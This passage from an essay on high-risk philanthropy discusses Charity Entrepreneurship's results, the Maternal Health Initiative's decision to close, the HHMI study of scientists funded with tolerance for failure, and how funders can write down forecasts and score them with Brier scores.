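A success this large might justify the money spent on all the other charities. By early 2023 the 23 charities had received about $24 million, counting launch grants and later fundraising. If the work in Malawi had been the only good that any of them did, the whole set would have saved a year of healthy life for every $570 or so. LEEP had also started nine more paint programmes and expected each to do about as much good as the one in Malawi. If they all did, the cost would fall to about $57. Another of the charities puts a competitive cost in global health at around $105,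 so LEEP's results would justify the spending on the whole set only if most of those nine programmes worked. This rough estimate leaves out Charity Entrepreneurship's own running costs and everything the other 22 charities achieved.

The $105 comes from the Maternal Health Initiative, which closed in March 2024. Its founders, Sarah Eustis-Guthrie and Ben Williamson, had trained nurses and midwives in northern Ghana to discuss contraception with women who had recently given birth. Before their main pilot, they set a target of raising contraceptive use by 10 percentage points, which they thought would save a year of healthy life for about $105. In *Why We Shut Down*, they report an average rise of about 3 points.

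That wasn't conclusive. The Maternal Health Initiative's closure post also reports a phone survey two weeks later, in which use had risen by 22 points in one of the programme's two versions. But only 41 women took part, and the founders doubted the result.

They closed mainly because of what they learned about pregnancies. Only a few earlier studies had measured whether this kind of counselling prevents pregnancies, and the two from sub-Saharan Africa found no effect. In the pilot, nearly all the women were breastfeeding and most were abstaining from sex, so they were unlikely to get pregnant anyway. The programme could have met its 10-point target and still done hardly any good. One of the founders wrote in Devex's *The case against funding postpartum family planning* that they weren't short of money, but no longer thought the work was worth doing.

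Kagel calls this a failure of the idea rather than of execution, and is fairly happy with how it turned out. Stopping was clearly a good decision, but starting is harder to defend. A 2021 study in Burkina Faso had reported, in a single line, that the counselling there made no difference to pregnancy rates. The founders launched in 2022 and noticed that line only after their pilot. A fair judgement of their decision to start depends on what they could reasonably have found out at the time, and this result was already published.

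The founders could also easily have recorded the programme as a success. Health workers often insisted that it was helping many people, even where the founders had seen that no counselling was taking place. During earlier tests, several clinics reported that every woman had received counselling and taken up contraception, but the founders thought these figures were obviously fake. A funder who relied on such reports would record few failures without knowing what its grants achieved.

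### Scientists with room to fail

Charity Entrepreneurship has no comparison group of equally able founders who went without its help. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso built one for scientists in *Incentives and Creativity* (2011). They studied investigators appointed by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large private funder of biomedical research. During the study period, HHMI funded investigators for five years at a time, let them change direction and tended to be lenient at the first review. A standard NIH grant was usually shorter, paid for a specified project and was hard to renew after poor results.

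The researchers compared 73 HHMI investigators with 393 scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes and mostly relied on NIH grants. They gave more weight to prize winners whose earlier careers most resembled the investigators', and compared how each group's work changed over time. This reduces the risk of crediting HHMI's support for results that came from picking scientists who were already better.

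HHMI funding was associated with 39% more papers overall and 96% more papers in the most-cited 1%. The investigators also published 35% more flops, meaning papers that did worse, after adjusting for age, than their least-cited paper from before their appointment. A reviewer who looked only at the flops would have rated HHMI lower, even though its scientists produced nearly twice as many major hits.

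Azoulay and colleagues took the extra flops as a sign that the scientists were taking more risks. The figures support that only weakly, since people who publish 39% more papers would have about 39% more flops even if they took the same risks. Their move into new topics is a clearer sign.

HHMI investigators usually had more money as well as more freedom, and they were outstanding scientists before HHMI chose them, so tolerance of failure may not explain the whole difference. A funder who offers the same patience to every applicant shouldn't expect the same results.

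### Counting the misses as well as the hits

Funders who use history to defend risky grants choose cases that succeeded. Coefficient Giving cites the Green Revolution, the contraceptive pill and the polio vaccine. *Swinging for the Fences*, from its partner foundation Good Ventures, gives a similar list, with many examples taken from a casebook on foundations' work. Such lists leave out funders who took similar risks and achieved nothing.

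Still, the size of the successes makes the case for risky grants hard to dismiss. Suppose conventional grants save a life for $5,000, and the Rockefeller Foundation deserves credit for only 1% of the billion lives that people attribute to the Green Revolution. Saving those 10 million lives through conventional grants would have cost $50 billion, which is enough to fund a great many failed grants. But the next funder also needs to know how likely such a success is, and we can't estimate that from three famous successes.

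Peter Wildeford, then called Peter Hurford, suggested a fairer test in *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* and offered $1,500 to anyone who would carry it out. One version was to take the ten biggest foundations between 1975 and 2000, add up the good done by their biggest hits, and divide it by all the money they spent. Wildeford would have been convinced if the result had been about as good as giving the money directly to poor people.

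It can be hard for a set of bets to break even when most of them fail. At the time, campaigns for cage-free eggs had received about an eighth of Open Philanthropy's grants outside GiveWell's top charities. If everything else in that group had failed, the campaigns would have needed to do about eight times as much good per dollar as the alternative for the group to break even.

The choice of dates matters a great deal because one success can determine the result. The Rockefeller Foundation's early crop research, McCormick's grants and the polio vaccine all came before 1975, so Wildeford's period would have excluded these three famous cases. Researchers should fix the period and the list of funders before looking at what the funders achieved.

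In March 2017 Wildeford and a colleague drew up a more detailed plan. A volunteer would find five large aid funders that took big risks and five that preferred proven programmes. From each funder's ten largest grants, the volunteer would pick two that had probably done the most good and two average ones. Wildeford and the colleague would then rank all 40 without knowing who had paid for them. Hiding the names was a good idea, but the sample was small for finding rare successes. If one grant in 100 is a hit, 20 grants picked at random from the risk-takers would contain none 82% of the time. Picking grants that had probably done the most good improves the odds, but only if the hits were among each funder's ten largest.

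Nobody completed the study. By August 2017 Wildeford had found that most of the foundations had no public digital records of their grants, and that the existing records usually started after 2000.

Funders could make such a study possible by publishing every grant with its cost and result. Coefficient Giving names some disappointments. Its grants for gene drives, a way of spreading altered genes through wild mosquitoes to fight malaria, have advanced the science but not yet saved any lives. It also says that many of its science projects finish without advancing their field, while others stall. Some of this work may still succeed, so a fair count would need a set date for judging results and a rule for counting unfinished work.

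### What to write down before the result

Good Ventures admits that it's harder to learn from grants when most are likely to fail, because one more failure is no surprise. Before each grant, its staff ask what success would look like and how the grant could fail, and later compare their answers with the results. Without such a record, people tend to remember having been more doubtful about the failures and more confident about the successes than they were.

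A specific forecast can include a probability, a deadline, a definition of success and a comparison. When GiveWell made a grant for a charity incubator at Evidence Action, it forecast a 55% chance that by December 2023 the incubator would lead to a new top charity one to two times as cost-effective as whatever GiveWell would otherwise have funded.

The funder in the running example could record the following before paying the $900,000.

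| What to record | The founder's project |
|---|---|
| Probability | 18% chance of success, with the pilot result and the other reasons for this figure |
| Definition of success | About 2,000 units within five years, measured by families' health and not by how many sign up |
| Comparison project | The conventional use of the same $900,000, which would produce 180 units |
| Worst case | 2% chance of 3,000 units of harm, if a faulty service makes families stop trusting the clinics |

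The worst case takes 60 units off the expected value of 364, leaving 304, so the project is still the better use of the money. The funder should later record how much good the project did as well as whether it succeeded. A project that produced 300 units would fail by this definition but still beat the comparison. Any harm should count against the total, even if the rest of the project went well.

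Once there are enough results, the funder can score the probabilities. A common method is the Brier score, which is the average of

(forecast − outcome)²,

where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose one project in 20 succeeds. Someone who gave each of them a 5% chance scores 0.0475, and someone who gave each 20% scores 0.07, so the method does penalise overconfidence. But someone who gave every project a 0% chance scores 0.05, almost as good as the accurate forecaster, and would have turned down the one success.

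For long shots, the founder should therefore forecast earlier steps as well as the final result. These should be steps whose odds are closer to even and whose outcomes will be known within months, such as whether a permit will arrive by June or whether 300 families will still be using the service after a year. Even then, it takes many results to judge how accurate the forecasts are. If 30 events each have a 20% chance, about six should happen, but anything from two to ten would be unremarkable.

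The organisation that refused the project should keep its own estimate of 4% next to the founder's original 20%. If they gave those same estimates for each of 20 projects, the organisation would expect about one success and the founder about four. To find out who was closer, the organisation would have to follow up the projects that went ahead without its money.
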